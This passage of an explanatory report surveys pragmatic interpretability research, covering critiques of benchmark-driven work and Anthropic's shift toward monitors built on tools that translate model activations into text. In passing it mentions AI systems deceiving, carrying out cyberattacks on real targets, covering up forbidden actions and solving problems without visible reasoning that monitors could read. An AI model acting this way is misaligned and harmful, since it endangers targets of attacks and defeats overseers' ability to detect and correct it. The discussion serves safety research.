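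An explanation that is useful for one purpose may not be useful for another. In the network with two copies, the explanation "A only" predicts the output for every ordinary input, but someone who relied on it to shut the network down by disabling A would fail. Nanda and colleagues similarly warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark but miss real deception.

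Other critics think the approach gives up too much. A commenter on the post argues that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody can predict their uses. Nanda and colleagues reply that this might be true and that part of the field should continue with basic science, but they expect curiosity to attract more researchers than its results justify. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that when researchers judge work by its scores against simpler methods, work that scores well survives whether or not it produced understanding.

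Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its team used to focus on fully understanding models by splitting them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Another reason is that the team needs to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

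Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text have become good enough for Anthropic to build monitors on them. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that such a tool can report thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given description. A researcher could test for false reports by giving the tool activity from a network with random weights, or from an unrelated text, and counting how often it still returns a plausible account of what the model was thinking.
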